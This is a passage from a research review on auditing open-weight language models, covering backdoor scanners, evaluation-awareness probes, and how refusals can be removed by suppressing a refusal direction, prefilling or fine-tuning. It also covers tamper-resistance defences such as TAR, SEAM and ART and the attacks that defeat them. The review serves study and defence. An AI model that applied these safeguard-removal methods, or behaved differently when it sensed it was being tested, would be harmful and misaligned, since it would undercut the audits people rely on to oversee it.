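These are good results, but they come from models with known backdoors. The researchers poisoned 45 of the 47 themselves and downloaded the other two, whose triggers were also known. They don't report finding a secret backdoor in a model that people use. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models would be about 5% (0.79^13). At that rate, a site that scanned 10,000 clean models would have to investigate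 about 2,100 false alarms.

The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model whose trigger is a user's obsessive interest in Harry Potter, which can be expressed in many ways. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

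Dictionaries may be more useful for explaining a known backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Dictionary entries distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers could suppress the switch only with certain other entries. An auditor who finds an entry that responds to a trigger therefore can't assume that disabling that entry will make the model safe.

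### Recognising a test

Audits are less informative if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Several groups have looked for signs of this in open-weight models with a simple probe, whose direction v is the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activation on test prompts) − (mean activation on ordinary prompts)

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applies such probes, built from 203 pairs of prompts, to 11 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that activations in all six of its models distinguish tests from ordinary use in at least some layers. The models' answers express this distinction only partly, so prompting alone would have given an incomplete picture. A comparison of successive Olmo 3 checkpoints showed that post-training sharpened the distinction.

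However, a probe may detect something simpler than awareness, such as the distinctive length or layout that test questions often have. To check for this, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* uses "evaluation awareness" to mean only information that separates the two kinds of prompt in one benchmark. Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model acts on it.

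### Tracing a fault to the training data

Goodfire's audits of Ai2's Olmo models went further because Ai2 publishes training data and checkpoints along with the weights. One of them, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, examines a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had introduced deliberately. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference training it complied with many of them if they also contained an instruction about format or length.

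Anyone could see this by comparing answers from the two checkpoints, but the probe helped find the cause. For each of 150 requests, the researchers subtracted the activations for the earlier checkpoint's refusal from those for the later checkpoint's harmful answer, then averaged the differences into one direction. In each of the 378,000 preference examples, they also subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, and they ranked the examples by how closely the result matched that direction. In many of the top examples, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

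The researchers then tested the explanation by retraining the model. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Keeping those examples but swapping their accepted and rejected answers reduced the rate by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Ranking the data cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a language model as judge. Goodfire sells its expertise in interpretability, but the evidence is strong because retraining showed that the examples contributed to the fault.

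Some faults are too rare to find with a few questions. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes a harmful request that OLMo 2 1B refused in all 50,000 attempts before its reinforcement learning stage, but answered about once in 100 attempts afterwards. An auditor would need to try that exact request about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Goodfire amplified the difference between the checkpoints and saw the model comply once in 25 attempts after only 5% of that stage.

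A later Goodfire project analysed Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, to predict what the model would learn from it. Ai2 (2026) reports that the analysis revealed a change nobody had thought to monitor. Preference training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas that kills the fish. The example is harmless, but it shows that searching training data can help auditors find behaviours they would not have thought to look for.

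### What these audits leave open

A clean result doesn't prove that a model is free of faults. The search by Rager and colleagues missed about a sixth of the topics that Tulu 3's training data teaches it to refuse, and the Microsoft scanner missed five of 41 fixed-response backdoors. In both cases the researchers could identify the misses only because they already knew which topics or backdoors were there.

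Weights also don't show whether a developer intended a trait. Rager and colleagues point out that a refusal may come from deliberate training or from a model generalising too widely, and that telling which requires the training data. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features they found came from. The Olmo data gives better evidence but doesn't settle the matter. Swapping the labels reduced the harmful behaviour so much that Goodfire suspects systematic labelling mistakes.

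An audit also applies only to the copy that the auditor examined. Rounding the weights of Perplexity's model was enough to bring back censorship, and deliberate fine-tuning can change far more. Casper and colleagues add that the spread of open-weight models is hard to track, so an auditor may not know which altered copies matter. Comparing an altered copy with the original helps. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a bias in a model's activations from which simple tools can identify the subject.

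### Whether anyone acted

Perplexity's correction is the clearest case of a company fixing a fault that outsiders had found. The fault was unusually easy to fix because the company ran the service itself and already had a version that didn't refuse.

Ai2 publicised Goodfire's work and described how changes to the data could reduce harmful compliance, but it did not announce a corrected Olmo model. The studies of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss don't report that the developers changed anything in response. None of the audits reports that a hosting site withdrew a model or that a government acted on the findings.

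## Why refusals can be removed from open weights

Refusal is one of the best-understood behaviours in released models. It depends on a small part of a model's computation, separate from the knowledge needed to answer the refused requests. Someone with the weights can therefore suppress refusals while leaving most of the model unchanged. Since 2024, researchers have found that refusal is more complicated than they first thought, but they have not shown that it is hard to remove.

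### One direction in 13 models

The idea that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction that largely governed whether the model refused. Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, warned that yoga poses "can put strain on the body" and that nobody should attempt them without proper guidance.

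Testing the direction both ways, by suppressing it and by adding it, supports the claim that it causes refusals. Activity along a direction may differ between refused and accepted requests without affecting the outcome, for instance because it tracks violent subject matter. If suppressing the direction stops refusals, the direction does affect the outcome, but perhaps only because the change damaged the model. Damage is a poor explanation for why adding the direction made the model fluently refuse a harmless request. These tests don't rule out other causes of refusal in the model.

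Suppressing the direction only slightly changed scores on the general-ability tests MMLU, ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports similar results for six newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On 1,000 MMLU questions, five models' scores changed by 0.7 points or less, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. Suppressing a random direction, as a control, changed scores by at most 0.6 points.

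The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues saw consistent losses on it, and Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues measured losses of 3 to 8 points in seven models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They also found other refusal directions, and suppressing those instead reduced the loss by 40% on average. Part of the loss therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction rather than from a necessary link between refusing and being truthful.

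### Knowledge beneath the refusal

These results suggest that refusal training adds a shallow decision to refuse and leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested this without removing anything from the models. The study used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B received each question in its original form and again without the answer options.

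Both models refused some of the open questions, Llama much more often than Qwen, but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same for questions they refused in open form as for questions they never refused, so the models evidently had the knowledge even when they refused.

When Llama processed an open-ended question, signs of a refusal built up gradually across the layers. When the question came with answer options, Llama selected a letter in the middle layers and the refusal never formed. The activations for open-ended questions that it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. Disabling the components that pick the letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about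 5%. The effect was small, and weaker still in Qwen, so competition between choosing a letter and refusing is probably only part of the explanation.

A score on such a benchmark therefore measures what a model knows and is not evidence of whether its safeguards work.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used Olmo 3's checkpoints to trace when the model's moral directions and its refusal direction appear. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining and had almost reached their final position by the end of it, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Fine-tuning later rotated them once but did not rebuild them. The refusal direction was largely new. Its similarity to the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was 0.155, which is above chance but low.

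Removing the refusal direction from Olmo 3 cut refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero. A measure of moral judgement barely changed (0.73 against 0.75), so the altered model could still tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones about as well as before.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that work independently, meaning that intervening on one does not disturb the others. They also found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. The direction that Arditi and colleagues had described as the single refusal direction was therefore one of many that would have passed their test.

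Other kinds of refusal besides the two that Son and colleagues compared also have their own directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, requests too vague to answer and requests beyond a model's abilities. The directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed in style, with one direction producing professional disclaimers and another producing brief expressions of confusion.

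Suppression was less uniform. After Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or impossible, or that treated the model as human. This may be because the categories of refusal share a core of entries in feature dictionaries, but each also uses some of its own. An auditor can't assume that a copy still has its safeguards just because it refuses some requests, since those refusals may have nothing to do with safety.

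Refusal is also spread over many layers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) distinguishes two mechanisms in Gemma 2 9B, one for dangerous content and one that deflects requests with remarks about the model itself. Suppressing the first in a late layer sometimes changed only the wording of the refusal, from "I cannot provide instructions" to a warning that the request was dangerous. The late layers therefore seem to affect both whether the model refuses and how it words the refusal.

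In models that reason in writing before they answer, several directions probably contribute to refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that the refusal directions at the end of the prompt and in the written reasoning have little in common. In gpt-oss-20b, the written reasoning can lead the model to refuse or to comply, and Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose removal ended refusals without making the text incoherent.

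The practical part of the 2024 claim has held up better than its description of refusal as one direction. A simple change still shifts a large share of refusals in most of the models researchers have tested, because the different directions overlap. But most of the corrections to the claim come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, whose internal mechanisms may be more redundant.

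### Recognising harm without declining

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. The distinction matters because Arditi and colleagues' direction might have represented harm itself, and a model that no longer registered a request as harmful would have no reason to decline it. Adding either of Zhao and colleagues' directions could make a model decline a harmless request. To tell the two apart, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

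In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the experiment counts "No" as a refusal, although answering "No" isn't declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work superficially, by prompting words typical of refusal. If so, the "No" could come from this effect as easily as from an unchanged judgement. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because "Certainly" is the opposite of what a push towards refusal would produce.

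Fine-tuning gives better evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate. Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed the models' internal signal of harmfulness. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals, also lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.

Other models show a similar separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that English and several Indian languages share a weak signal of harm in the middle layers of a multilingual model. The change that produces the refusal grows in the late layers, along a nearly unrelated direction (a cosine similarity of at most 0.10). This may be why such a model can detect harm in every language but refuse more consistently in some than in others. *HARC* (2026) reports a separation between harmfulness and refusal in certain layers across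 five model families.

Prompting, fine-tuning and suppressing directions seem to exploit much the same weakness: a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Why refusals fail is disputed, but this favours the view that interpretability has explained an existing weakness more than it has created a new one. It also gives developers something specific to repair. In Olmo 3, refusal responds to a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson studied. That causal test covered one model and 42 pairs of requests, and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B appeared to draw on broader moral content. Nobody yet knows whether basing refusals on more of what a model has learned would make them harder to remove.

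Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses the surviving signal to screen prompts. In Qwen2, it classified persuasive jailbreak prompts with 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made for such screening. A company that hosts an altered model could run a detector like this alongside it, but a person who runs the model privately has no reason to.

### When only one subject is affected

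A July 2026 study reports removing refusals in a single domain from a trillion-parameter model. A model modified this way could be less hazardous than one that complies with every request. Authorised security testers, for example, do not need a model that also answers questions about weapons.

The same selectivity makes an altered model harder to recognise. Suppose a hosting site tests each uploaded model with 200 harmful requests, spread evenly over ten subjects, and the original model refuses them all. A copy that has lost its refusals in one subject answers 20 requests, so its overall attack success rate is 10%. Many unaltered models have higher rates, so the site would probably let the copy through. If the site calculated the rate for each subject separately, it would find 100% in the altered subject and 0% in the other nine.

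Separate scores for each subject help only if the test includes the altered subject. An alteration might, for example, remove refusals only on a narrow topic within computer security, and the model could still refuse general questions about hacking. An auditor who does not know which topic was altered would need many more requests to check every such topic.

Comparing the file with the developer's original shows that someone has changed it but not why, and many harmless modifications also change the weights. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces, which suggests that comparing activations might reveal the subject of the change. However, they studied models that had learned something new, not models whose refusals had been removed. Hosts also can't compare a copy with its original if the uploader doesn't disclose which model it came from.

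### What a compliance score measures

Most claims about refusal removal rest on an attack success rate, which depends heavily on who or what scores the answers. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a success. A warning that a request is dangerous, like those from Gemma 2, may then count as compliance. To guard against this, Arditi and colleagues also had a second model judge whether each answer was harmful.

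*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two scoring methods with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 62% of the time and wrongly counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes. GPT-4 agreed 92% of the time, with 4.8% false positives. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes. If p is the true success rate, m the share of successes that the method misses and f the share of failures that it counts as successes, then

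reported rate = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

For a model that really answers 10% of harmful requests, phrase matching would report about 57% and GPT-4 about 13%.

Model judges can also disagree. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, scored one prompt-based attack with three judge models and got success rates between 6% and 88%. Some of that range may reflect real differences in the attack's success, because the judge also guided the attack. They propose a stricter method that gives a model only the answer and has it reconstruct the request. The answer counts as a success only if the reconstruction matches the real request better than it matches most of a set of decoys.

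They then applied four scoring methods to models that had lost their refusals through a change along an internal direction:

| Scoring method | Qwen | Ministral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the request | 12% | 58% | 64% |
| Model judge, yes or no | 12% | 72% | 72% |
| Model judge with a detailed rubric | 40% | 76% | 96% |
| No stock refusal phrase | 88% | 98% | 94% |

The measured success rate for removing refusals from the Qwen model was either 88% or 12%, depending on the scoring method. The reconstruction method, which gave the 12% figure, misses many real successes, so that figure is probably too low, but 88% is likely far too high. Even judges that usually agree with people can err in one direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors overstated the attack's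 success.

### Wrong answers and lost ability

A model that answers a harmful request may still answer it badly. Few researchers can safely check instructions for causing serious harm, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then attacked those refusals and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

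tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

where the accuracy after the attack counts only the questions that the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a tax of 91%, so only about 8% of the resulting answers were correct. Fine-tuning away the refusals cost little accuracy.

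Nikolić and colleagues didn't test using directions to remove refusals. Their closest test was fine-tuning, which also changes the model rather than the question. The result suggests that people who hold the weights can avoid most of the capability loss. Better models may also lose less under prompt attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured average losses of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, both closed models.

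Some models perform worse on tasks harder than MMLU after their refusals are removed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests four reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. With two exceptions, scores fell after removal, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. A test that asks for only one letter would miss most of this loss, because small errors can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

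Removing refusals can also change a model's judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes altered Gemma and Qwen models that made market predictions from the same evidence as the originals. The altered models predicted a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often and used fewer words of doubt. Gemma became less confident and Qwen more confident, which makes it hard to predict what removal will do to another model. Neither the altered models nor the originals predicted the market better than a coin toss. Two other apparent effects came from a mismatch in how the models' weights were rounded and from an outdated chat template, so a small difference between an altered model and its original isn't necessarily due to the removal of refusals.

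## Whether training can make safeguards last

Developers can train a model so that its safeguards take longer to remove, but the defences that outsiders have tested so far don't stop a determined person who has the weights. Most of these defences protect against fine-tuning on harmful examples. They do so imperfectly and sometimes make the model much worse at ordinary tasks. People can get past the two best-known defences by suppressing refusals without any fine-tuning.

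### Rehearsing the attack

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing in its current form. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) also rewards it for behaving safely after someone has attacked it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has a safeguard and adjust its weights θ to minimize

λ₁ · E[L_safe(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

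E is an average over simulated attacks. L_safe is low when the attacked model still behaves safely, which for refusals means that it is more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. L_keep is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to the original ones. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the two losses. Without L_keep, the training could succeed by replacing the weights with noise, which would make the model resistant to tampering but useless.

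In each round, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps and measures L_safe on it. The program computes what change to the attacked copy's weights would make it safer, and applies that change to the original. An exact calculation would also include how changing the original alters the course of the attack, but this isn't feasible for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift δ, so that attack(θ) = θ + δ.

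The choice of L_safe matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high error on the attacker's training examples, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attack quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over many possible next words worked better, and eventually held back the simulated attack at every step.

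TAR worked best for restricting knowledge. Llama 3 8B originally answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark correctly. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the average after 26 fine-tuning attacks was only 35.2%. With the four other methods compared, the average after the attacks was between 61.3% and 66.0%. But TAR lowered the model's score on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

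Refusals were harder to protect. After five fine-tuning attacks on a model with ordinary refusal training, the attack success rate averaged 72.5%. TAR lowered the rate only to 63.9%, and the model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only fine-tuning attacks.

### Making harmful training destructive

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a defence called SEAM. An attacker can still fine-tune the model on harmful examples, but doing so is meant to ruin the model's general ability.

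The method relies on gradients. A gradient lists how quickly a model's error would rise if each of its weights increased, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples and g_o the gradient on ordinary ones. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the error on ordinary examples by about

−η (g_h · g_o)

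If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the ordinary error rises. For example, in a model with only two weights, where g_h = (2, 1), g_o = (−1, −2) and η = 0.1, the step lowers the harmful error by 0.5 and raises the ordinary error by 0.4.

SEAM creates this conflict by minimizing

L_unlearn + αL_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_o)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the gradients, −0.8 in the example. L_unlearn makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage on the way. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers left out the cosine term, attacks no longer harmed the model's general ability, which is good evidence that the conflict between gradients causes the damage.

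One experiment with SEAM used seven categories of harm to build the defence into Llama 2 7B and other categories to attack it. The strongest attack gave the undefended model a harmfulness score of 77.5%, while its average on general tests stayed at 48.9%. After the same attack, the SEAM model scored 0% for harmfulness, but its general average fell from 50.9% to 26.6%, leaving it nearly useless.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general average stays above 30%. No attack in their main comparison met this standard, but the mildest attack narrowly did in the experiment with new categories, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general average of 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the same attack brought the undefended model's harmfulness score to 27.1%.

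Destroying an attacker's copy of a model is only a small setback. Wang and colleagues found a ruined model extremely hard to restore, but the attacker still has the original download and can try again more gently. Wang and colleagues tested some attacks that adapt to the defence. They left it to future research to test stronger attacks, which add a specific harmful ability while protecting the model's other abilities.

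### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Both defences assume that an attacker will train the model on harmful examples. The model usually has the harmful knowledge already, so the attack in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) skips the training and suppresses the refusal direction in models with SEAM or TAR. The table shows the share of harmful requests in each of three test sets that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered before and after the attack.

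| Test requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on AdvBench and HarmBench. TAR did better, but its results are less certain because two of the paper's tables disagree. The main results table, used for the figures above, gives TAR 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while a later table on smaller numbers of attempts gives 68% and 77%. If the 77% is correct, the 33%, which is TAR's best result in the main table, is wrong. The TAR model also answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before anyone attacked it, about four times as many as the model without TAR.

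Suppressing the SEAM model's refusals did not trigger the damage SEAM is designed to cause. That damage comes from gradient training on harmful examples, and suppressing a direction involves no such training. The model scored 63.0% on MMLU before its refusals were suppressed and 61.5% afterwards, so an attacker would keep nearly all of its general ability.

The success rates overstate what a single attempt achieves. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the change and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With one variant picked at random, SEAM's rate on AdvBench was only 4%. Many weak attempts can add up to a high total. If each of 96 variants independently had a 4% chance of working on a request, the chance that at least one would work is

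1 − 0.96^96 ≈ 98%

But someone who can practise on a few requests doesn't need all 96 attempts, because some variants work much better than others. A single variant, chosen because it had worked on a separate set of requests, succeeded on 84% of AdvBench, and ten chosen this way reached the full 96%. On HarmBench, the first choice succeeded on only 8%, but five choices together reached 90%.

Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies of both defences. Their TAR training simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original work, and they trained SEAM on different data than its developers used. The original versions might have held up somewhat better, but neither defence includes anything designed to withstand this kind of attack.

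*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), a separate study, supports the general finding. It tests a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, a model given safety training from the start of pretraining, and Qwen3.5-9B. All three gave substantially more harmful answers after refusal removal or after attacks that use only the model's input text.

Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling the model's answer, which requires no interpretability. Prefilling had a modest effect on the 8-billion-parameter models, raising SEAM's rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 6%. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, it raised the rate from 1% to 34%, more than suppressing the refusal direction did.

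### Rehearsing refusal removal

If a defence fails because it never rehearsed a particular attack, developers can add that attack to the training. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which suppresses the model's refusals during training and teaches the altered model to be bad at harmful answers. It minimizes

−γ₁ log E_harm(θ′) + γ₂ E_refuse(θ)

where θ is the original set of weights and θ′ is the set after refusal removal. E_harm is the altered model's error when it predicts harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training makes this error larger. E_refuse is the original model's error when it predicts suitable refusals. The factors γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance. In each simulated attack, the program uses the layer where suppressing refusals helps the attacker most.

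According to the paper's summary, ART lowers the success of refusal removal and prefilling by 10% to 20%. In the detailed results, adding ART to models that already had SEAM or TAR lowered the success rate of refusal removal by 16 to 21 percentage points. Used alone, ART lowered it by 34 points on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 44 points on a small Gemma model. The next table gives attack success rates for Llama on BeaverTails.

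| Defence | After fine-tuning | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning, and SEAM gave almost no protection against refusal removal. Combining TAR with ART gave some protection against both, but refusal removal still succeeded on two-thirds of the requests.

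TAR's rate after refusal removal is 83% here but 26% in the earlier table, although both tables use BeaverTails and the same Llama model. Different models judged the answers in the two tables, which may explain much of the gap. Comparisons within one table are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

Defences also make models less useful. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 68.0% on MMLU without an added defence, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. SEAM's developers had measured a loss of less than one point on Llama 2. The small Gemma model refused no harmless requests before ART was added and 11% afterwards, although ART reduced such refusals in the version that already had TAR. A developer that wants people to choose its model is unlikely to accept a loss as large as TAR's for partial protection.

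### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Tests of one or two defences can't show how widespread the problem is. For a broader comparison, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result.

The researchers kept a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, an attack may seem successful when it has only produced a broken model that agrees to everything but would be of little practical help to an attacker. When the researchers looked only for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

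All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under the attack that worked best against them, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model answered 74% of requests.

In 14 of the 21 models, the most severe attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreak prompts. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning. An attacker who didn't know about the strongest method would lose very little by using a common one.

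TAR was the most resistant of the five defended versions, with a worst-case score 0.12 below that of the undefended model. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 10% for the original. However, its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before the attacks, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it was real, since the score rose only to 24% when a model judge graded the answers by their content.

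The researchers then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Most barely changed the attacks' results, and some seriously damaged the models. Two defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but the models were still highly harmful after the attacks. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

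Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 for harmfulness and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives. Some of the smallest models scored lower, mainly because their harmful answers were less specific and convincing, not because they refused more often.

### Whether interpretability adds to the danger

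TamperBench supports the view that interpretability has so far added little for attackers who can already fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning defeated the safeguards of all 21 models without anyone needing to find a refusal direction. The benchmark's only attack on a model's internal representations was comparatively weak against models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Suppressing the refusal direction was not among the nine attacks, so this isn't a direct comparison. Kuo and colleagues did compare it with fine-tuning, and suppression had the higher success rate against every defence in the table except ART on its own, where fine-tuning did better. But their fine-tuning attack was fairly weak, since only 10% of its examples were harmful. Neither study shows which method is more effective when attackers do their best with both.

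The effect on cost is clearer. Refusal removal needs less computing than fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try it first.

Interpretability would become more dangerous if developers found a defence that reliably stopped fine-tuning from removing safeguards. Whether a safeguard held would then depend on whether it withstood refusal removal, and the results for SEAM show that a defence against one attack may offer no protection from the other. Withholding interpretability research wouldn't solve this problem, because developers need the same research to build and test defences such as ART. The training of one of the five defended models in TamperBench included simulated refusal removal, but after malicious attacks that model refused about as rarely as the undefended one.

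### Why developers' own tests mislead

Research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because a developer can test only some of the possible attacks and an attacker needs only one that works.

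If S(a) is the number of steps that attack a needs to remove a safeguard, and A is the set of attacks someone has tested, then the measured resistance is

R(A) = the smallest S(a) for any a in A

Adding an attack to A can only lower R or leave it unchanged. Every published figure is therefore an upper limit on the safeguard's true resistance, and may be far too high if A is small. An average over many attacks, such as TAR's 35.2%, can also hide a few that succeed.

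*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps across 28 attacks. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites their work, claims resistance to only hundreds of steps.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retested TAR's restriction on biosecurity knowledge. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and counted the steps until the model answered more than 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. At the lowest of five rates, the model with TAR never passed 60% in 510 steps. At the other four, it did so after an average of 66 to 126 steps. An undefended model needed 10 to 30 steps at those four rates, so TAR made the attack take about three to seven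 times as many steps.

Someone who had tested only the lowest learning rate could honestly have reported that TAR survived the attack. Rosati and colleagues found the same weakness in the other defences they retested, and concluded that no earlier method withstands standard fine-tuning once the tester varies that rate.

Even the order of the training examples in a test can make a defence look strong. Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their tests always used the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with different random orders and changed nothing else, some runs defeated the defence.

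Shuffling is normal practice, so an attacker would probably defeat RepNoise by accident. Qi and colleagues also found that the results for these defences could change drastically when they ran the same fine-tuning with another program, slightly changed its settings, or altered the format of the test questions, so the defences don't give much security.

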